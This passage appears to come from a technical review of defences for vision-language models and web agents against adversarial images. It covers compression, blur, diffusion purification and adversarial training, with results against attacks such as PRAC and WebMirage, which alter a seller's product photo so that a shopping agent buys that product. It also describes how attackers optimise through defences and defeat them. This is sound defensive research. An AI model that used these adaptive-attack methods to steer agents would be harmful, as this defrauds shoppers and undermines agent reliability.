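$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,q,t}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta),q),\,y\big)\big].$$

On LLaVA-1.5, cyclic shifts produce only $14\times14=196$ different alignments with the cells, so an attacker could train on all of them. It is an open question whether one faint pattern can work for every alignment and every image, and finding one may well be harder than fitting noise to a single photograph.

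### JPEG against attacks on web agents

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) considers a dishonest seller who uploads a product photo to an honest web shop. A shopping agent looks at a screenshot with five products and chooses one to buy. The attack, PRAC, changes the seller's photo by at most 8/255 so that the model concentrates its attention on it. Each pattern is made for one photo, but Seip and Hein averaged over all five positions on the page and over many competing products. The noise is faint and confined to the photo, which covers only 6.7% of the page.

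Simple processing was then applied to the attacked images. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent chose the seller's product, which is about 20% with clean photos.

| Processing | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| Darkening by 15 steps | 89.3% | 78.0% | 97.5% | 73.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 2/255 | 83.5% | 60.5% | 94.9% | 66.2% |
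| Noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 20.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Light blur (0.5 pixels) | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Stronger blur (1 pixel) | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75, attack optimised through JPEG | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |

JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting, reduced the attack's success to roughly chance on all four models. For the last row, Seip and Hein added a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the optimisation, then tested the new images with real JPEG compression. This raised success on Qwen3-VL from 21.6% to 53.3%. The recovery was much smaller on GLM-4.6V, so JPEG still made the attack harder.

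Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG or blur is a practical defence. JPEG changed some pixels by about 101 steps, while the attacker could change them by only 8. They warn that such strong processing may stop an agent from reading small text, but they didn't measure whether it does.

JPEG compression doesn't always stop an attack, even when the attacker hasn't planned for it. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), the WebMirage attack also alters a product image, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. JPEG at quality 75, a one-pixel blur and moderate random noise all weakened the attack, but each left its success rate above 75%. Clean accuracy was at least 89.3%.

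#### Training the attack on many JPEG settings

If an attacker has prepared for JPEG compression, a defender might still defeat the attack by using a quality setting the attacker didn't expect. Lin and colleagues tested this in AgenticPure on 126 TextVQA photographs, all with questions that Qwen3-VL could answer when the images were clean. They attacked each photograph in several ways, with noise of at most 8/255 over the whole image, and counted the most damaging attack. They optimised one of these attacks to survive JPEG at random qualities between 60 and 95.

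JPEG at quality 20 was well outside the attacker's original training range and kept 66.9% accuracy. Adding an attack trained on qualities from 10 to 95 reduced this to 57.1%. At quality 30, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.9%. At quality 50, close to the original range, the new attack made almost no difference (47.9% and 47.1%). Some of JPEG's apparent robustness therefore came from the gap between the attacker's training range and the defender's setting. But the 57.1% at quality 20 is still far better than the 22.8% the model reached without a defence.

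The results were much worse on web-shop pages, where Lin and colleagues let the attacker change one product photo, covering about 6% of the page, by up to 64/255. Such changes are visible but left the products recognisable to people. With no defence, at least one of eight attacks made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28.3%. The table shows how well the processing worked against the attacks and how much it reduced performance on clean pages.

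| Processing | Clean cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 4.0 points | 30.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 5.5 points | 48.3% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 points | 68.3% |
| 3 bits per colour | 3.0 points | 36.7% |
| 2 bits per colour | 10.0 points | 35.0% |
| Noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 2.5 points | 30.0% |
| Noise, standard deviation 32/255 | 6.5 points | 48.3% |

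With only 60 pages, differences of ten points may be due to chance. Still, only the harshest JPEG setting let the agent decide correctly on most pages. Those decisions depend on product photos, and the same setting would probably reduce accuracy more on tasks that require reading small text.

Lin and colleagues also ran PRAC on their own pages. With Seip and Hein's JPEG and blur settings, accuracy was 95.0% to 96.7% against PRAC, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the stronger attacks that Lin and colleagues had optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

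When the attacker optimised through the exact defence and on the same page, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG at quality 60, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with noise of 16/255. This attacker also had more attempts at each page, so knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole drop. Diffusion purifiers, which rebuild the image with a generative model, preserved more accuracy in the same study, as the next section describes.

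### What changes for borders and patches

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these operations affect universal borders for VLMs. The closest evidence comes from patches. Ai and colleagues processed images that carried up to four of HardPatch's noisy regions. The noise was limited to 16/255 inside each region, and the attack was not adapted to the defence. For LLaVA-1.5, the average similarity between the reply and the attacker's text fell from 0.831 to 0.772 with smoothing and to 0.756 with JPEG. Clean images score about 0.45, so the operations removed only 15% to 20% of the attack's effect on similarity. But both averages are below the attack's target of 0.8, so its success rate may have fallen by a larger proportion.

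For models that control robots, *Detect and Suppress* (2026) notes that JPEG and Gaussian blur gave limited protection against patches in an earlier study.

The rest of this section is inference from how the operations work. For a border or patch that uses the full colour range, the arithmetic changes:

- **Bit-depth reduction** leaves a pixel alone if its colour values are 0 or 255, since both remain available at any depth. An attacker who uses only those extremes loses nothing.
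- **Added noise** of 8 steps is small next to a pattern whose pixels lie 127 steps above or below mid-grey.
- **JPEG** at quality 75 changes each brightness wave by at most about 30, while the waves in such a pattern average about 127. Fine colour detail would suffer more, because of the reduced colour resolution.
- **Blur** of one pixel would reduce random noise of ±127 to about ±45, which is still more than five times PRAC's limit.

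SmoothShift's filters would do even less than plain blur, because they are designed to keep strong edges. Guided filtering gives the original pixel a weight of roughly $v/(v+\varepsilon_g)$, where $v$ is the variance of the nearby colours and $\varepsilon_g$ sets the strength. With $\varepsilon_g=0.01$, for example, and colours on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight is about 0.09 for noise of ±8/255 on an even background, so the filter averages most of the noise away. For black-and-white noise, the weight is about 0.96, so the pattern passes almost unchanged.

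However, a pattern may stop working even if it remains visible. Five of the eight attacks on Lin and colleagues' web-shop pages used smooth, broad patterns of up to 64/255. Together they hit their target on 41 of 60 pages, but on only two after the software halved the photo's size, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again. The attacks that Lin and colleagues optimised to survive such processing still succeeded on 31 pages, down from 37. High contrast alone may therefore not be enough, and an ordinary border could fail after JPEG compression, though that would be little evidence that a border trained through JPEG would also fail.

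#### A border after a shift

A cyclic shift moves a border without removing any of it. If a 336 by 336 image with the 6-pixel frame is shifted 3 pixels down and 3 to the right, the outer half of the bottom strip reappears above the top strip, and the right side wraps round to the left in the same way. The frame is then 9 pixels thick at the top and left and 3 pixels thick at the bottom and right. Its 7,920 pixels still occupy the same 92 cells, but each cell now holds a different part of the pattern. A 7-pixel shift in both directions would gather the whole frame into two strips, along the top and the left, and leave only 47 cells with any border in them.

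If a border depends on alignment as much as faint noise does, these shifts should disrupt a border that the attacker optimised in a fixed position. They could do even more damage to scattered squares that match the cells exactly. But attackers can also train for shifts, as Bailey and colleagues did with their moving patch, and a high-contrast pattern is easier to make work in many alignments than faint noise is.

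Rescaling affects the layouts differently. Enlarging the picture by about 4% on a canvas of fixed size crops out a 6-pixel frame entirely, while a patch in the middle stays in place and grows slightly.

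## Can a generative model clean the image?

JPEG compression and blur remove detail without replacing it, so applying them more strongly soon removes what the VLM needs. A generative model has learned what natural pictures look like and can fill in missing detail. A defender can therefore cover the attacker's pattern with much heavier noise, then use the model to redraw the picture before passing it to the VLM, a method called purification.

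### Noise first, then a new picture

Most current purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. Purification starts partway through that process, with a noisy copy of the incoming image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method for image classifiers under the name DiffPure:

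1. Choose a noise level $t$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. Shrink the image's colour values towards mid-grey and add random noise:
$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$
3. Run the diffusion model from level $t$ down to 0, removing some of the noise at each step.
4. Pass the result to the classifier or VLM.

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the schedule $\bar\alpha_t=\exp(-0.1t-9.95t^2)$. At $t=0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 colour steps out of 255, and at $t=0.2$, about 92. A typical universal perturbation changes each pixel by at most 16 steps.

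### Why noise hides a small change

Noisy copies of a clean image $x$ form a Gaussian distribution around $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x$. Noisy copies of the attacked image $x+\delta$ form another, with the same spread, around $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance:

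$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\bar\alpha\,\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)} .$$

As the noise grows, $\bar\alpha$ falls and the divergence shrinks, so the noisy image holds less evidence of the attack. But the formula applies to any difference between two images. If $\delta$ turns a 3 on a price tag into an 8, the same noise hides that change too, and the diffusion model may then generate either digit. The defender therefore has to add enough noise to hide the attack without losing the picture's content.

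Nie and colleagues proved that the same is true of whole collections of images. As the noise level rises, the distribution of attacked images moves steadily closer to that of clean ones.

#### A border in the formula

The table compares four perturbations of a 300 by 300 image, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. The border and corners change every colour value they cover by 0.5. The last two columns give the noise level at which each perturbation's divergence equals that of 8/255 noise at level 0.10 or 0.20.

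| Perturbation | Squared size $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | Matches 8/255 at 0.10 | Matches 8/255 at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 everywhere | 266 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noise of 16/255 everywhere | 1,063 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Four 20×20 corners | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 6-pixel border | 5,292 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The border has about 20 times the squared size of the 8/255 noise. The defender would have to add noise with about 4.5 times the standard deviation to hide the border equally well, which would also destroy much more of the photograph. The border has only five times the squared size of 16/255 noise, and the corners have about the same squared size as that noise.

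This argument is loose. At level 0.2, the divergence for an 8/255 perturbation is about 1,000, so anybody who had both images could easily tell which one lay under the added noise. Reducing the divergence to 1 would take a level of about 0.79, which leaves almost nothing of the picture. Purifiers work at much lower levels, probably because the diffusion model isn't given $\delta$ and generates a plausible natural picture, which wouldn't contain the attacker's faint texture.

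The formula also doesn't account for where the changes are. Under noise of 92 steps, a change of 8 steps disappears in any single pixel, but a change of 127 steps often shows through. A diffusion model might therefore treat a high-contrast border as part of the scene and redraw it. The corners have less than a quarter of the border's squared size but the same contrast, so they may be no easier to remove. But a pattern may stop working long before it disappears, in which case the formula overestimates the noise needed.

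### How purifiers choose the noise level

DiffPure uses one level for the whole image and for every image. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of raising that level for an ImageNet classifier under an attack that takes the purifier into account. At a level of 0.2, accuracy on clean images was 74.0% and robust accuracy was 40.6%. These figures were 72.9% and 48.2% at 0.3, and 61.7% and 41.7% at 0.4. Beyond 0.3, the purifier destroyed more useful content than it recovered. If a border did need a level of 0.49, the defender would be well past this point.

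Nie and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The limit is the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with $t$, so it is never smaller than the perturbation. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) treats a limit of this kind as a weakness of DiffPure. But purified images may be closer to the originals than the limit allows, so accuracy measurements are better evidence.

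#### More noise where the model looks

Pei and colleagues' purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the regions that most influence the classifier's decision, which it finds from the classifier's internal activations. The noise level is 0.4 in those regions and 0.2 elsewhere. From 0.4 down to 0.2, the diffusion model denoises only the important regions, while DC keeps the rest at a matching noise level by adding fresh noise to the input image. Below 0.2, the model denoises the whole image.

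On ImageNet, DC reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% under attack, better than DiffPure at any of its three levels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, DC's accuracy under the strongest attack was 59.4%, compared with 56.8% for DiffPure and 66.0% for the best classifier trained on attacked images.

#### A level for each image

SSNI sets a separate noise level for each image, based on an estimate of how perturbed the image is. F3 also purifies with noise. Lin and colleagues note that F3 works at any image resolution, but they did not test it.

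Fu and colleagues designed DiffCAP for VLMs. It adds noise in steps of 0.01 and after each step computes the image's embedding, the vector a CLIP encoder produces for the whole image. Once two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the result. Fu and colleagues set the threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities for the two groups looked alike.

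They also prove that enough noise restores the right class, as long as the classifier can still recognise the clean image with the same noise added. The standard deviation required is proportional to $\|\delta\|$, so this proof also implies that the border needs 4.5 times as much noise as 8/255 adversarial noise does. But the proof doesn't cover the levels DiffCAP uses. Suppose a classifier picks the right class 90% of the time under noise and a single rival class otherwise. For 8/255 adversarial noise on the 300 by 300 image, the theorem would then require a level of about 0.80, at which no classifier could recognise much. In practice, DiffCAP typically stopped at a level well below 0.075.

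The table gives some of Fu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 under attacks not adapted to the defence, with CIDEr scores for captions and accuracies for TextVQA answers. JPEG-DL is JPEG compression with trainable settings.

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 16/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
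| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 109.7 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

Both diffusion purifiers still worked at 16/255, where JPEG-DL offered almost no protection. On TextVQA, DiffPure lowered the score on clean images by 16 points and was hardly any better than JPEG-DL under attack, because the diffusion model blurs or misdraws small letters. DiffCAP adds less noise and lowered the score by about 9 points.

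DiffCAP also worked against steering, where an attack makes the model describe something the attacker chose. Fu and colleagues tested it against a published attack of this kind on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, and scored how closely the response matched the attacker's text. The average score was 0.730 without a defence and 0.465 with DiffCAP, compared with 0.419 for clean images.

A purifier's effect depends on which vectors it cleans. CLIPure corrects only the encoder's single summary vector for the picture and leaves the pixels unchanged. This works well for classification, which uses that vector. LLaVA-1.5 writes captions from the vectors of the individual cells, and CLIPure raised its caption score at 4/255 only from 3.1 to 3.4.

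#### Learning from attacked pictures

In CoDefend, Zhu and colleagues retrain InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean images. The model learns to produce the clean image when given the attacked one and an instruction to remove adversarial noise. A second model adds a protective sentence to the user's question.

CoDefend trains its diffusion model on pairs that include attacked images, whereas DiffPure uses no attacked images in training. A defender could presumably add images with borders and patches to CoDefend's pairs. The purifier might then fail on layouts missing from the pairs, although Zhu and colleagues report that it also resists attacks it was not trained on.

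### Purifiers in front of a web agent

In AgenticPure, their study of JPEG and other simple processing, Lin and colleagues also tested the purifiers DC, SSNI and DiffCAP. They ran images through each purifier before passing them to Qwen3-VL-8B for the same web-shop and TextVQA tasks. The diffusion model accepts images of 256 by 256 pixels, so they cut each page or photograph into overlapping tiles of that size, purified the tiles and blended them back together.

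#### The cost of shrinking the image

DC's original software shrinks the whole image to 256 by 256 pixels. This lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points on TextVQA and 16.5 points on web-shop pages. An older VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 58.8 points on TextVQA. When a four-step version of DC processed the image in full-resolution tiles, Qwen3-VL lost only 4.0 points on TextVQA and 3.0 on web-shop pages. Much of the damage that earlier studies attribute to purification may therefore come from shrinking the image.

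The 4.0-point figure depends on voting. Purification is random, so Lin and colleagues purified each photograph 20 times, asked the VLM about every copy and took the most common answer. Without voting, accuracy on clean photographs fell by an average of 10.8 points across four purified copies. One pass of the four-step version took 1.4 seconds per photograph on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so 20 passes would take about 28 seconds, plus the time the VLM needs to answer 20 times. The original 200-step version took 64 seconds per pass and was no more accurate.

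#### Protection on web-shop pages

The attacker could again change one product photo by up to 64/255. The second column of results gives robust accuracy on the same 60 pages against the hardened attacks, which Lin and colleagues had optimised to survive simple processing but had not optimised against the purifier. The last column gives robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the purifier.

| Purifier | Clean cost | Attacker doesn't know the purifier | Attacker knows the purifier |
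|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% | not tested |
| Fixed level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 83.3% | 50.8% |
| Fixed level 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% | not tested |
| Fixed level 0.4 | 15.5 points | 83.3% | not tested |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 points | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| DC, 4 steps, level 0.3 outside the mask | 5.3 points | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| DC, 200 steps | 3.0 points | 86.7% | not tested |
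| DC, page shrunk to 256×256 | 16.5 points | 80.8% | not tested |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% | 30.0% (20 pages) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 points | 31.7% | 10.0% (20 pages) |

Four-step DC kept 85.0%, while JPEG, bit-depth reduction and added noise kept at most 40.0% at settings that lowered performance on clean pages no more than DC did. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC kept 78.3% and the simpler methods at most 28.3%. On 273 new pages, against the full set of eight attacks, DC kept 83.2% and the simpler methods at most 44.0%. The advantage is much larger than chance could explain.

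DC's attention mask did not contribute to this. When Lin and colleagues removed it and used level 0.2 nearly everywhere, robust accuracy against all eight attacks fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that chance could explain. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC scored 78.3% against the hardened attacks with or without the mask. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

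SSNI's estimates worked less well than a fixed level of 0.175. Both reduced performance on clean images by the same amount, but the fixed level kept 75.0% against all eight attacks, while SSNI kept 56.7%. On tiles covering the attacked photo, SSNI's average estimate was about 0.079, almost the same as for the clean photo, because the estimator treated the attacker's smooth, broad patterns as ordinary picture content.

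DiffCAP did little better than no defence. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of its stopping rule, with different encoders and thresholds, and none kept more than 35.0%. They also reproduced DiffCAP's published classification results to within one point, so an error in their copy is unlikely to explain the poor results. A fixed noise level of 0.048 kept 33.3%, which suggests that DiffCAP stops adding noise too early on these pages.

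Both methods did much better against faint noise over the whole image. With the noise limited to 8/255 on TextVQA photographs, accuracy was 87.6% with DC, 84.7% with SSNI, 60.6% with DiffCAP and 22.8% without a defence. SSNI was 3 points behind DC on faint noise but 28 points behind on the stronger, confined perturbation, so a test that used only faint noise would have made the two look about equal.

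#### When the attacker knows the purifier

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against attackers who know about it and found that it remained effective. With a limit of 8/255, LLaVA-1.5's caption score was 114.9 under the most thorough of these attacks, against 122.2 on clean images with DiffCAP. But the attack was probably weak, because it passed gradients through the purifier as though purification left the image unchanged, averaged them over only three random runs and stopped after 50 rounds. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, yet on TextVQA one version of the attack left LLaVA-1.5 with 24.3% accuracy, compared with 22.7% under an attack that ignored DiffCAP.

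Lin and colleagues computed exact gradients through every denoising step, drawing two fresh noise samples in each of 60 rounds. Four-step DC fell to 57.5%, and a fixed level of 0.2 fell to 50.8%. Both diffusion purifiers lost a lot but still did far better than JPEG at quality 60, which had kept only 8.3% under the same kind of attack.

Even these figures may overstate how well the purifiers work. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 rounds on 20 pages and restarted it once, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed level and 2.5 points for DC. They did not run this check on the version of DC with level 0.3 outside the mask, which kept 80.8% in the main test. That result is promising, because the extra noise lowered accuracy on clean pages by only about 2 points, but a longer attack might reduce the 80.8%.

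Lin and colleagues fitted each of these informed attacks to the page they tested it on, so the results do not show how well a universal pattern would survive purification.

### From a product photo to a border

Fu et al. and Pei et al. used only attacks that add noise to the whole image. Lin et al.'s web-shop attack is confined to a photo, but the pattern it adds leaves the photo recognisable. A border or patch can completely replace the pixels it covers.

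The web-shop results are still informative about borders, because the perturbations were similar in total size. Changing every colour value in a 176 by 176 pixel product photo by 64/255 gives a perturbation with a squared size of about 5,850, slightly more than the border's 5,292. According to the divergence formula, it should be 22 times as hard to hide as 8/255 noise on the 300 by 300 image, yet a fixed level of 0.2 was enough to keep 83.3% accuracy. The formula therefore seems to overstate how much noise a defender needs against a confined pattern, at least when the attacker doesn't know the purifier.

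The purifiers apparently didn't have to erase the pattern either. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the smooth patterns' energy remained in the product photo after purification. The median was 91% with four-step DC and 62% with a fixed level of 0.4, yet the agent usually chose the right product.

Contrast may matter more than total size. The noise at level 0.2 is larger than a change of 64 steps but smaller than the border's 127 steps. Lin and colleagues tested a contrast close to the border's on ten pages, letting an informed attacker change the photo by up to 128/255. Accuracy fell to 30% with four-step DC and 35% with a fixed level of 0.2, compared with 20% for guessing. Changes that large may also have made some products hard to recognise, so the purifier's failure may not explain every error.

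A defender might be able to use much stronger noise against a border than against a patch. In Lin and colleagues' study, almost all the accuracy lost on clean images came from purifying the parts the agent needed. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else reduced it by 0.8 points. In many photographs, the outermost few pixels contain nothing important, so a purifier could redraw them at a high noise level every time without first looking for an attack. A wide enough strip would also cover small patches in the corners. This method would not help with a patch in the middle of the picture, and on a screenshot it could damage menus and buttons along the edges.

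## Does training on attacked images make the model robust?

Adversarial training alters the VLM, unlike image processing and purification, which alter only the picture. The defender attacks each training picture using the model's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the attack. The trained model runs at its normal speed because the image needs no extra processing.

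The defender looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is now the correct answer and the loss $L$ is large when the model gets it wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few rounds of projected gradient descent, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. The model practises only on changes that the inner step can produce. For the VLM encoders below, that means faint noise over the whole image.

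Training on attacked images puts the defence in the model's weights, so an attacker who computes gradients through the model automatically takes it into account. Such attacks are therefore a harder test than attacks on JPEG or SmoothShift that ignored those defences.

### Retraining CLIP's encoder

Many open VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP, and a defender can retrain the encoder alone and put it back in the VLM. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors for phrases containing class names, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. TeCoA attacks ImageNet photographs to make CLIP choose the wrong phrase, then trains the encoder on the attacked photographs so that CLIP chooses the right one.

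*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. Training against ImageNet's class names can distort how the encoder represents everything else. TeCoA also lets the lengths of the encoder's vectors drift, since CLIP measures closeness by the angle between them, which is a problem because VLMs such as LLaVA use the lengths too.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_0$, and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to minimise

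$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The vector for the attacked picture has to stay close to the one the original encoder produced for the clean picture. Since $\delta=0$ is one of the allowed perturbations, a small loss also keeps the clean vectors near their old values, so the rest of LLaVA can stay as it is. Training took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP.

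The formula compares only one summary vector per picture. But FARE, unlike CLIPure, also changes the weights that produce the vectors for individual cells, which is probably why it protects LLaVA.

The choice of training attack affects what the encoder learns to protect. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs in several ways and measured how similar each remained to its class name and to a written caption. TeCoA's attack cut the average similarity to the class name from 0.285 to 0.120, but similarity to the caption fell only from 0.313 to 0.203. Training on this attack therefore gives the encoder less training in protecting details that the class name leaves out. Their method, QT-AFT, adds an attack on the caption. Across 16 datasets not used in training, it averaged 51.6% clean accuracy, compared with 50.3% for FARE and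 43.3% for TeCoA, and it was the most robust on 12 of them.

#### Preferring the right description

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, train the encoder inside a complete VLM. They borrow preference optimisation, a way of teaching a language model to favour one answer over another:

1. Ask the VLM to describe a clean picture and an attacked version of it. The first description, $y_w$, is the preferred answer, and the second, $y_l$, is the rejected one.
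2. Make $y_w$ more likely for the clean picture and $y_l$ less likely for the attacked one.
3. Make $y_w$ more likely for the attacked picture as well.

If $\pi_\theta$ is the VLM's probability for a description and $\pi_0$ that of a frozen copy, step 2 minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x+\delta)}\right),$$

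where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. Step 3 adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x+\delta)$. Liu and colleagues include it because a model can satisfy step 2 by learning to prefer one kind of text while ignoring the picture. They contradict themselves on whether a larger $\lambda$ improves robustness or clean accuracy. Robustness seems more likely, since $\lambda$ multiplies the loss on attacked pictures.

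Liu and colleagues change only the encoder's weights. To save computation, they train it with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then move it into LLaVA-1.5.

#### What the retrained encoders gain and lose

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores with each encoder under noise fitted to each image. The number after an encoder's name is the limit on the noise used in training, so FARE-4 was trained on noise of up to 4/255.

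| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| AdPO-2 | 114.3 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 32.2% | 10.2% |
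| AdPO-4 | 109.2 | 65.3 | 47.8 | 30.0% | 10.1% |

AdPO lowers clean caption scores the least and protects captions best under attack, but even AdPO-4 keeps less than half of the undefended clean score at 4/255. Results are worse for reading text, where no encoder gets above 10.9% on attacked TextVQA images and FARE-4 loses 9.5 points on clean ones. If every error counts the same, FARE-4 would reduce total TextVQA errors only if attackers altered more than about 47% of the images. Chen and colleagues, who cite a later version of AdPO, report better TextVQA results for it, with 35.5% on clean images and 17.6% at 4/255.

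The retrained encoders also make LLaVA report more objects that aren't in the picture. On a test for these errors, LLaVA's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed objects, fell from 84.5 with ordinary CLIP to 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

The same encoders resist steering very well. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, testing each on 25 images with an attack of 10,000 rounds and a limit of 4/255. The attack succeeded every time with ordinary CLIP and never with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4.

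Images optimised on ordinary CLIP also hardly affect the retrained encoders. On one set of attacked COCO images, the undefended LLaVA scored 3.1, while LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 105.3. This helps against attackers who use ordinary CLIP as a surrogate, though they can download the robust encoders and use those instead. It can also mislead testers, because a border made for ordinary CLIP might fail on FARE even though one made for FARE would succeed.

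### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that brief retraining on ImageNet overfits the encoder to that dataset. They trained a CLIP-type encoder on attacked images from the beginning, using pictures and captions from the web. The attack alters pictures so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The first stage used about 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two attack rounds per picture. Two shorter stages raised the image size to 336 by 336 and the rounds to four, and the last one doubled the noise limit from 4/255 to 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

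The resulting encoder is called ΔCLIP, and LLaVA with this encoder is ΔLLaVA. For a second layer of defence, Wang and colleagues also attacked the images during instruction tuning, the stage at which LLaVA learns to answer questions, and called the result Δ²LLaVA. The noise pushes the model towards the wrong next token, and the model trains to predict the right one. When they tried this second stage with ordinary CLIP, the model broke down completely, so the second stage seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

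Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, used image classifiers that others had already trained on attacked images, which saved them the pre-training. To see which would suit a VLM, they fitted a linear map from each classifier's vectors to CLIP's and attacked the result with noise of 1/255. Robust accuracy fell below 60% on every dataset for two smaller models trained on ImageNet alone, while two large models trained on web-scale data stayed robust. The researchers then trained LLaVA with the two large models as image encoders, so that the language side could adapt to them.

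The table compares the two approaches, with FARE-4 as a common reference. Δ²LLaVA-8 used noise of up to 8/255 in instruction tuning.

| Study and model | COCO: clean, 4/255, 8/255 | TextVQA: clean, 4/255, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang: ordinary CLIP | 121.7, 4.4, 2.6 | 37.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Wang: FARE-4 | 106.8, 52.8, 30.4 | 26.2%, 10.2%, 4.2% |
| Wang: ΔLLaVA | 120.1, 100.1, 76.4 | 42.7%, 29.8%, 17.7% |
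| Wang: Δ²LLaVA-8 | 108.6, 95.4, 81.3 | 38.2%, 32.4%, 22.5% |
| Malik: ordinary CLIP | 126.5, 3.6, 2.4 | 44.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Malik: FARE-4 | 117.3, 35.1, 18.0 | 33.4%, 9.7%, 7.0% |
| Malik: Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.4, 76.6, 47.1 | 24.3%, 14.5%, 10.2% |

FARE-4's caption score at 4/255 differs by almost 18 points between the studies, so comparing models within a study is safer. Both approaches roughly double FARE-4's caption score on attacked images. Part of ΔLLaVA's lead may come from its larger encoder and the amount of training data.

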